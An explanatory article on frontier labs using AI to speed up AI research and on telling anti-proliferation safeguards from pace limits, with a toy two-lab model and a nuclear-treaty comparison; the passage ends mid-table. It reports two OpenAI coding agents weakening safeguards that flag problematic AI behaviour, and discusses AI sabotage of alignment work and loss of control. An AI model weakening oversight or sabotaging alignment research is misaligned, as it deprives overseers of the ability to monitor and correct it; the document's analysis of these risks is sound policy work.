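# Anti-proliferation safeguards and limits on self-accelerating AI development

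## How AI speeds up AI development inside a lab

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Writing software is a large part of building a new model, and existing models can write software, so the labs use their own models heavily. Automated AI research is research and engineering on new AI models that AI systems do instead of people. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and each generation speeds up the next.

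Labs have adopted safeguards as this work has grown. Many keep a powerful model away from rivals or the public. Others govern how the lab itself uses the model, and only some of those slow the lab down. Telling these safeguards apart requires knowing how a lab does its work and where it uses AI.

### What it takes to make a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the lab runs enormous amounts of text through thousands of chips and adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Later training makes this predictor useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a program, a checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The finished weights are enough to run the model, so anyone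 who copies them has the model too.

Most of the daily work happens around these big training runs. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments before they commit chips to a large run. They test each version of the model for ability and dangerous behaviour. Engineers maintain the infrastructure software, which spreads one job over thousands of machines and often breaks. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) divides this work into six phases, following a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

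AI agents (models that use tools in a loop to carry out long tasks on a computer) now take part in all six phases, but very unevenly. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase, code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown considerably, while high-level planning was still a very small share. One OpenAI team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments.

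Anthropic's experience is similar. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The size of these speedups depends on how slow the starting code is, so they do not carry over to real training runs, but the comparison with a skilled person is still valid.

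In another test, Anthropic had AI agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

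Agents remain weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It asked Claude to propose a next step for each, and a second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that step with the researcher's. Claude's step was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' steps were judged better only about 20% of the time.

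### Once round the loop

Suppose a lab finishes a new model and its staff start using it at once, perhaps months before any customer can. A lab's use of its own model is called internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use the model. Researchers give the model the coding and debugging that used to fill their days. Each experiment then takes less staff time, so the lab runs more experiments or gets the same answers sooner. Some experiments lead to a better training recipe or faster code, which the lab uses in its next large training run. That run produces a stronger model, which the staff start using in turn. Internal acceleration is the amount by which a lab's own use of AI speeds up its progress.

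OpenAI's researchers have described something close to one full cycle of AI helping to develop AI. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they credited people with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A lab can run this loop without releasing its models to the public. Keeping a model internal may even speed up the loop, because chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and this trade-off came up in ten of the interviews. Release also exposes a model to distillation, which means training another model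 on its outputs to reproduce its abilities. Labs distill their own large models into small, cheap versions, but a rival can also distill a public model without access to its weights. One doctoral student in the study expected labs to keep their large models internal for this reason and sell only the cheap versions.

Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The most common argument for release was financial. A startup founder said that labs have to raise billions every year from investors, who want to see revenue.

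### People, chips and time

When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall gain. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI agents did four fifths of the work ten times faster, the whole process would run about 3.6 times faster. Even if they did that share instantly, the whole process would run only 5 times faster.

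People are one such slow part. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude began to produce more code than staff could read. Agents also need people to steer them. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Computing power is another bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its stock of chips had also grown a lot, so the agents were not the only cause of the increase. OpenAI expects chips to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

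Training time also limits how much agents can speed up research. An experiment that needs three weeks of training takes just as long when an agent designs it. Agents can make the code more efficient or run ten experiments at once, but running ten at once requires ten times as many chips.

Researchers disagree about how much overall AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and estimates that doubling the overall speed of progress in this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that about five times faster labour would be enough to double progress. If that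 is right, a true fourfold gain would bring a lab close to double speed, whereas on Anthropic's estimate it would add rather little.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The outside evaluator METR later measured the company's improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, The Rundown AI reported.

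### The companies' figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of its research and development that AI does. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI and weighted each task by the human working time it takes. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and that none of the work Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. Anthropic's paper also includes measures of how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes.

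The method calls for some caution. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so it was partly grading its own share of the work. Weighting by hours also gives little weight to a decision that takes an afternoon but determines what a hundred people do for the next quarter, and people still do that kind of work themselves.

OpenAI measures something else, namely how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers hand them. For its September report it had an AI classifier read through agent sessions, judge whether each had succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have needed. It published newer figures, with an updated method, on November 18 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

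| Tasks handed to agents at OpenAI | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August 1 to October 18) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% (August 1 to October 18) |

Researchers may have learned over those months which jobs to delegate, and OpenAI warned that the rise does not separate the effect of better models from that of better delegation. The figures also don't cover work that nobody delegated. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on a selected part of its research work, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research work, so the two numbers do not show which company has gone further in using AI for research.

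Coding-agent use is climbing faster than either. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted the trend using what the agents' work would cost at list prices, which was $2,400 a day for the median OpenAI researcher in October. This measures activity and partly reflects more expensive models. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

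### From partial automation to recursive self-improvement

All of these figures describe partial automation. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build better successors, which do the same in turn. In its full form, no person needs to take part. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes partial from full automation by who checks each improvement. In most of the published work, a program generates the signal that a change was good, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system makes, approves and applies its own changes. The most open-ended systems would also rewrite their own standard for improvement, but almost nobody has published work on those. The survey finds that self-improvement works best where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and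 degrades where they can't. Its evidence about work inside the labs is limited to what they publish.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, either because more chips and data don't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since no ability it can measure has levelled off. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results, and each round of gains builds on the one before. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes this is probably where things are heading. In the third, AI systems build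 their own successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast development goes. Anthropic is least certain about whether such systems would stay under human control.

Its main argument against a stall is that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. If so, gains can compound before AI develops a researcher's taste.

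Many researchers are unconvinced that this will lead to explosive growth. Field and colleagues found that nearly all their interviewees could imagine AI taking over AI research, but that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. Critics such as François Chollet hold that returns diminish, or that basic constraints prevent runaway self-improvement. The interviews do not establish how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and some came through a training programme for AI safety research. They also took place in August and September 2025, before nearly all of the company data above existed. Those data show rapid automation of the work, which is compatible with scepticism about explosive growth.

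### Why the speed worries people

Twenty of the 25 interviewees, including some who doubted an intelligence explosion, placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Some of the fear is about control, because today's models occasionally act against their makers' intentions. If such a model helps to build its successor, the fault may carry over or grow, while people read less and less of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the danger that AI systems could sabotage experiments on alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) or poison the training of later models. In a milder case that has already occurred, two coding agents inside OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to a company incident report described by EconoTimes.

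Safety work may also run out of time. According to KSL, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, although Anthropic counts anything that serves both safety and capability as capability. Faster research could help, since an automated researcher can study safety too. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building one, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

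The interviewees' most frequent concerns were concentration of power and progress out of public view. A lab that reserves its best model for internal use could pull far ahead before anyone outside noticed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

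### Two places to intervene

Some policies keep other organisations from getting AI that can speed up AI development. For example, a lab may guard its model's weights against theft, block distillation, or decline to sell its strongest model. These anti-proliferation safeguards reduce the number of organisations that can use AI in this way, but they do not stop the lab that has the model from using it to speed up its own work. Other policies, called pace limits, make a lab advance more slowly than it otherwise would. Many rules for internal use are neither. A requirement to monitor agents, for instance, is an internal safety condition. It makes the work safer and may slow it, but slowing it is not the aim.

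Competition pushes labs toward the first response. Anthropic thinks that slowing development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. If one lab paused alone, that would mostly change which lab leads. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but concedes that verification is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. By this argument, a lab has good reason to hold rivals back while it continues its own work. Holding rivals back offers much less protection against a loss of control at the leading lab, where the most capable models are already helping to build their successors.

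## How to tell a limit on a lab from a limit on its rivals

A lab that announces limits on a powerful model may be limiting its customers, its rivals, its own staff or the speed of its own AI development. Policy proposals often mix these. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, sets out seven categories of ideas for governing automated AI research. One would make the research more transparent, and another would extend the US lead to give the country more time to manage the risks. None of the seven headings is a limit on how fast a lab may develop AI.

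### Three kinds of measure

An anti-proliferation safeguard restricts people outside the lab, such as customers, competitors, thieves and foreign governments. It succeeds if they cannot use, copy or obtain something the lab has.

An internal safety condition applies to the lab's own staff and agents. The lab may have to log what its agents do, run them in an isolated environment, or test a new model for sabotage before researchers can use it. Once the lab meets the condition, it can do as much AI research as before.

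A pace limit is meant to reduce how much progress a lab makes. It might be a cap on the computing power that agents may use for AI research, or a period in which the lab may not use its newest model to build the next one. If the lab complies and still makes as much progress as it would have without the limit, the limit has failed.

The word "pacing", which became common in 2026, can mean either a pace limit or an internal safety condition. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* uses it to mean intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he then explains pacing as ensuring that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models. A lab that could do all its safety work overnight would meet that description without slowing down.

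In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note from the group Forethought, Davidson (2025) proposed precautions a lab should have in place before it lets AI greatly speed up its work. This early list contains all three kinds, and the right-hand column classifies each item by the definitions above.

| Precaution proposed by Davidson | Kind |
|---|---|
| Security that stops a state from stealing the weights | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
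| Alignment, confinement and monitoring, so that AI cannot corrupt the training of later models | Internal safety condition |
| Outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions, including rapid gains in capability | Internal safety condition, or a pace limit if the outsider can refuse because of speed |
| A commitment not to advance faster than the lab can safely handle | Pace limit |
| More than twice as much computing power for running AI on alignment as on capabilities | Pace limit in effect, if the total is fixed: capabilities get less than a third |
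| Better measurement of the speed of progress | None of the three, but a speed limit depends on it |
| Governance that lets the lab put the public interest above shareholder value | None of the three, but it affects who can waive a rule |

Davidson gave the speed limit lower priority than security, alignment and outside oversight. The security measure must also stop the lab's own AI from hacking its servers, so it is partly an internal safety condition.

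### Five questions

Five questions help to sort a measure whose name or announcement is unclear:

1. Whose activity stops?
2. Does the rule apply to internal use, or only at release?
3. Does it bind a lab with no rival close behind?
4. Is the lab slower than it would have been?
5. Who can waive the rule, and can an outsider check it?

In a Twitter thread, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision to use its top model for frontier research while hindering others from doing the same. Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should be barred from using it to work on frontier AI, and that everyone else should have access to it. Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement up to as many people as possible than slow it, but argued that a lab that does want to slow it, and has the best model, should start with its own staff.

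A lab can use a model for months before any customer does. If a rule takes effect only at release, the lab can keep the model private and go on using it for research. A rule on internal use therefore has to take effect when the lab begins to use the model, or earlier, during training.

A rule depends on rivals if it would have no effect once every other lab closed. A ban on distillation by competitors would have no effect in that case, but monitoring of internal agents would still catch sabotage, and a cap on computing power would still slow research. Some pace limits are harder to classify because they contain an exception for rivals. Davidson's speed limit lapses if keeping it would make the lab fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Such a limit constrains a lab that is far ahead but may lapse in a close race, when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

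Judging whether a limit has slowed a lab requires estimating how fast the lab would have moved without it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if the rest of the lab's research continued. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, thinks the modelling slightly understates the delay. By the same modelling, a lab that always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research would lose about two to four weeks. The length of an announced pause is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Staff can use a pretraining pause to improve the recipe for the run, but during a wait before internal use they go without the new model's help.

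Waivers and checks determine how far anyone can rely on the answers. Under Davidson's proposal, a lab could also replace its safety policy with one that sets a higher speed limit. The limit would be much firmer if an outside body had to approve the change.

Checking is difficult even with good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This anti-proliferation safeguard made it harder for outsiders to judge the lab's own acceleration. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on the redactions.

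### A two-lab model

A small mathematical model makes it easier to see why the distinction matters. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any real lab. It has a leader and a follower, whose speeds are:

leader: b(1 + a)

follower: f(1 + sa) + cG

Here b is the leader's speed with people alone, and a is the proportion AI adds to that speed. The follower's speed with people alone is f. The follower can get a share s of the leader's AI help, for instance by paying to use the leader's released model. G is the gap between the labs, and c is the rate at which the follower closes it by copying, through distillation, published papers, hired staff or theft. One unit of progress is what the leader's people would achieve in a year without AI.

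Take b = 1, a = 1, f = 0.8, s = 0.5 and c = 0.5. The leader moves at 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 a year. Before any copying, the follower moves at 0.8 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.2. As the follower drops behind, it has more to copy, so it speeds up until it also moves at 2. The gap then stays constant at

G = [b(1 + a) − f(1 + sa)] / c = (2 − 1.2) / 0.5 = 1.6.

At the leader's speed, 1.6 units is almost ten months of progress.

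The value a = 1 is a reasonable guess for late 2026, because METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would put a at about 0.8. The uncertainty is large. METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other labs.

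If strict anti-proliferation safeguards are now adopted, s falls to 0 because the leader stops selling access to the model, and c falls to 0.25 because the leader makes copying harder. The gap grows to (2 − 0.8) / 0.25 = 4.8, or about two years and five months of the leader's progress. The leader still moves at a speed of 2, while the follower slows to 1.2 at first and gradually returns to 2 as the gap widens. In this model, the safeguards put the follower further behind without permanently slowing it.

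A pace limit lowers a instead. If the leader cuts its own use of AI until a = 0.25, its speed falls to 1.25. The effect on the follower depends on where its AI help comes from. If that help shrinks in proportion, the follower's speed before copying is 0.9 and the gap settles at 0.7. If the leader keeps selling the model at full strength, the follower's speed before copying stays at 1.2 and the gap shrinks to 0.1.

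| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's speed before copying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Strict anti-proliferation safeguards | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Leader limits its own AI use, and the follower's help shrinks too | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Leader limits its own AI use but keeps selling the full model | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Leader limits its own AI use, and the follower has equally strong AI without limits | 1.25 | 1.6 | Follower overtakes |
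| Both labs, each with its own AI, accept the same limit | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

### Catching up with the leader's own model

The terms s and c represent a well-known argument against the idea that the first lab to automate AI research will stay ahead. Suppose a leader trains a model that helps train a better one, which helps train a third. A fast follower could take the third model and use it to build a fourth without the cost of the earlier steps, and might end up ahead.

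The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model internal and selling a weaker one, selling narrow products instead of a general agent, or limiting how much outsiders can run the model. Running thousands of automated researchers takes a great deal of computing power, so a usage limit could stop a customer, even one with access to the same model, from copying the leader's methods at scale. These defences all fail if someone steals the model's weights.

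In the two-lab model, access to the leader's AI lets the follower catch up but not overtake. Even if the follower got all of the leader's AI help (s = 1), it would move at 1.6 before copying, and the gap would settle at 0.8. Copying adds less as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. To pass the leader, the follower needs to be faster than the leader without copying, which can happen if it has better people or more chips, or if the leader slows down.

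### The main objection to acting alone

A leader that limits itself may lose its lead to a rival. Suppose the leader cuts a to 0.25 and moves at 1.25, while the follower has developed equally strong AI and uses it without restraint. The follower then moves at 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6, before counting what it gains by copying. If it starts 1.6 behind and copies at the original rate of 0.5, it overtakes the leader after about two years and five months. From then on the follower has the most advanced AI, which improves at 1.6 a year instead of 2.

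In the model, unilateral restraint still produces a slowdown of a fifth. The extra time makes the world safer if the other lab is as careful as the original leader. But if that lab monitors its agents poorly or ignores warning signs, the extra time may be worth much less than the lead that the more careful lab gave up.

Amodei's plan follows this reasoning. The first of its three steps, which Anthropic committed to alone in September 2026, is to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. This makes it possible to check a pace limit but does not slow the company. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks coordination could give labs time for safety work while preserving their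 commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Anthropic has since gone a little further alone by committing to try the 14-day wait.

Lifland answers the objection differently, arguing that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. The first pause would use up some of that lead in the hope of a deal.

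The leader could also widen its lead before slowing down. If it had first used anti-proliferation safeguards to build a gap of 4.8 and reduce copying to 0.25, the same unrestrained follower would need about six years to overtake it instead of two years and five months. The exact times depend on the numbers chosen, but a larger lead and less copying would give the leader more time in any case. Davidson also argues for strong security because coordinating a pause could become extremely difficult if a reckless state steals the weights. Safeguards against rivals can therefore make it easier for the leader to limit its pace, but they do not make it do so, and a lab can instead use a larger lead to run further ahead.

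Howard's rule avoids part of the problem because it applies to whichever lab is in front. If the follower overtook the leader, the follower would have to stop using its model for frontier work. People at the top lab could still improve AI without the model, so the frontier could still advance, contrary to the thread's claim that by definition it would not. Suppose the front lab gets no AI help and the other gets full help. With b = 1, f = 0.8 and a = 1, the two labs take turns in front, neither pulls away, and both advance at about 1.33 a year, a third slower than 2. However, every lab near the front would have to accept the rule and agree on how to rank the models.

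### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is race pressure. The leader affects the follower only through the AI help and ideas the follower can get from it. Neither lab changes its spending, caution or plans in response to the other, although real labs do. A follower that loses access to the leader's AI may spend more on its own, which would undo part of the effect of cutting s. A leader with a large lead may feel safe enough to slow down, or may see a chance to win outright.

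Davidson describes how automation could make such reactions worse. While progress depends on buying more chips, labs have to wait for new hardware and investment, and each can estimate a rival's progress from how many chips the rival has. If AI produces very rapid advances in software alone, these delays disappear and a lab can no longer rule out that a competitor is racing ahead in secret. Labs may then believe that they must "rush or fall behind". A speed limit that others could verify would reduce this fear, so it could slow rivals as well as the lab that adopted it.

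This analysis also leaves out revenue. It treats the fall in s as free when the leader stops selling its best model, but those sales may pay for the chips that determine the leader's own speed. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a slower lab may lose less business than one would expect from the race, and a pace limit would cost less than it appears to.

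The model also assumes that *a* stays constant. If better models make AI research faster, *a* rises as the leader advances, the leader accelerates, and the gap may never settle. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If *a* does rise, a pace limit adopted early would matter more than the table suggests, because each gain it delays would have helped produce the next. For the same reason, a lab that adopted the limit alone would lose more ground than the table suggests.

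Finally, a single measure of progress doesn't show what a lead is good for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances also affect national power. A country slightly behind on models might lose little, which would weaken the objection to slowing down unilaterally. The objection would be much stronger if a small lead in AI could outweigh everything else.

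### Hard cases

A lab might test every new model for sabotage before letting its researchers use it. If the review takes three weeks, the lab loses some time, but the rule is still an internal safety condition because the lab could comply without losing any time if it learned to test faster. A pace limit slows the lab however efficiently it complies. A wait of a fixed length is a pace limit because effort can't shorten it.

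A review delays the use of a new model, but this may slow the lab only slightly. Suppose a new model would raise a from 1 to 1.2, and the review holds it back for three weeks of a 26-week cycle while staff use the older model. The lab's average speed over the cycle falls from 2.2 to about 2.18, a loss of 1%. The loss is larger if the delay also holds up the model's successor, and it can be very large if the model fails the review and the lab can't use it until the problem is solved. A review that a model can fail could therefore slow the lab much more, depending on how strict the tests are and who decides the result.

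Moving chips away from research is the opposite case, because it is certain to slow research even though it has another purpose. One proposal in Import AI's list would devote more computing power and talent to running models and building new applications, with the stated aim of spreading the benefits of AI. A lab that had to do this with a fixed stock of chips would have fewer for experiments. Davidson's rule on alignment computing works in a similar way, but it does not cover the chips used for training, and a lab could drop it if the lab risked falling behind a less cautious rival that spent a smaller share on alignment.

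How much a requirement for human approval limits a lab depends on how closely people review the changes that AI proposes. If they have to understand every change, their reading speed limits the lab's progress. If they approve changes in seconds without reading them, the requirement barely slows the lab and adds little safety.

### Where routine development ends

Many proposals would allow ordinary AI assistance but restrict recursive self-improvement, so they need a way to distinguish the two. The term "recursive self-improvement" is loosely defined. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects definitions from several decades, including Nick Bostrom's from 2014, in which an early AI designs an improved version of itself and the process may continue to "radical superintelligence". On that reading, a lab whose staff use AI to write code is far from recursive self-improvement.

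The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is trying to draw a more practical line. Its *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced the project in August, with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as partner. The project's page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, defines recursive self-improvement in two parts. An AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable. It then uses the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound.

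This definition excludes a single improvement that doesn't lead to others, such as AI making a program faster once. It is less clear whether the definition covers what frontier labs do now. A lab as a whole already has the compounding loop, but people still choose many of the steps and no AI system carries out the whole process alone. The answer depends on what "meaningfully" means and on who must start each new round, the AI or its human users.

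The institute expects gains to build up across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than a single moment when the line is crossed. It says there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the project's series, discusses which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model is less worrying as a coding assistant than as a system that proposes, tests and approves changes to its successor.

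Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, also regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Mundane uses, such as making a chip's calculations more efficient or writing code to filter data, are at one end. Models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding are at the other. A scheme in *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, divides the spectrum into five levels. The scheme places no extra limits on ordinary research assistance. AI that optimises toward a fixed goal must run in isolation with logging, and AI that forms its own hypotheses is also subject to compulsory outside tests and limits on resources. AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits. The scheme would in principle ban unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement.

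The scheme's demands change in kind as well as strength. Isolation and logs are internal safety conditions, while limits on resources can slow the lab directly. The scheme would also stop the same system from controlling every stage of the loop and require human approval for major changes. Its weak point is the boundary between levels, because one lab may have agents at several levels on the same day, and a company would have a reason to describe its work as belonging to a lower level.

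A rule would have to cover both new training runs and improvements to the software around a model. That software divides up tasks and coordinates the agents. *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that improving it can make the same model more capable. A lab could do this many times between training runs, so a rule that applied only when the lab trained a new model would miss those gains.

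A pace limit can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting an input, such as the computing power available to agents that do AI research. The lab and its inspectors would still have to agree on which work counts as AI research, but not on whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

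## Which nuclear treaties restrained newcomers, and which bound the weapon states

Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, so inspectors have long relied on measuring and controlling these materials. This means they seldom have to prove that a weapons programme has begun. Over eight decades, governments have tried both to hold back newcomers and to limit the states that already had the bomb. Several of their treaties have ended, so we can see whose activity each one stopped.

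### A plan to bind everyone

The first American proposal would have covered every state, including the United States. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. It had 11 that year and no other state had any, according to estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen reprinted in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

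Baruch built on a report by a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. That report had deliberately left out enforcement, but Baruch added set penalties for violations such as illegal possession of a bomb, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Under his plan, no state could use its United Nations veto to escape them. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto and wanted states to abolish atomic weapons before setting up the authority.

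Disagreement over whether disarmament or controls should come first was a serious obstacle. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, Washington refused to give up its bombs until adequate controls were in place, because American forces were demobilising quickly and Soviet troops remained in Europe. The Soviet Union did not want to accept controls while the United States alone had the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin was close to having a bomb and feared that the plan would lock in the American advantage, even if only briefly.

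A different order might not have saved the plan. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission approved the plan on December 31, 1946, then opposed it in the Security Council, where it failed.

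By then the United States had also turned to secrecy. A law of August 1946 denied American nuclear information even to Britain, which had helped build the bomb during the war. The law did not stop other countries from building the bomb. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* lists first tests by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The law also did not limit American production, and by 1960 the United States had more than 20,000 warheads.

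### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1960s governments settled for trying to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which means the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

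The table summarises the main duties in UNODA's official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The last column gives the closest equivalent among measures for AI labs.

| Article | Duty or right | Who has it | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or help a non-weapon state get them | Weapon states | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
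| II | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Non-weapon states | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
| III | To accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use | Non-weapon states | A way of checking Article II |
| III | To export nuclear material and equipment to non-weapon states only under inspection | All members | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
| IV | To use nuclear energy peacefully and share in the technology | All members | None; it is part of the price paid for Article II |
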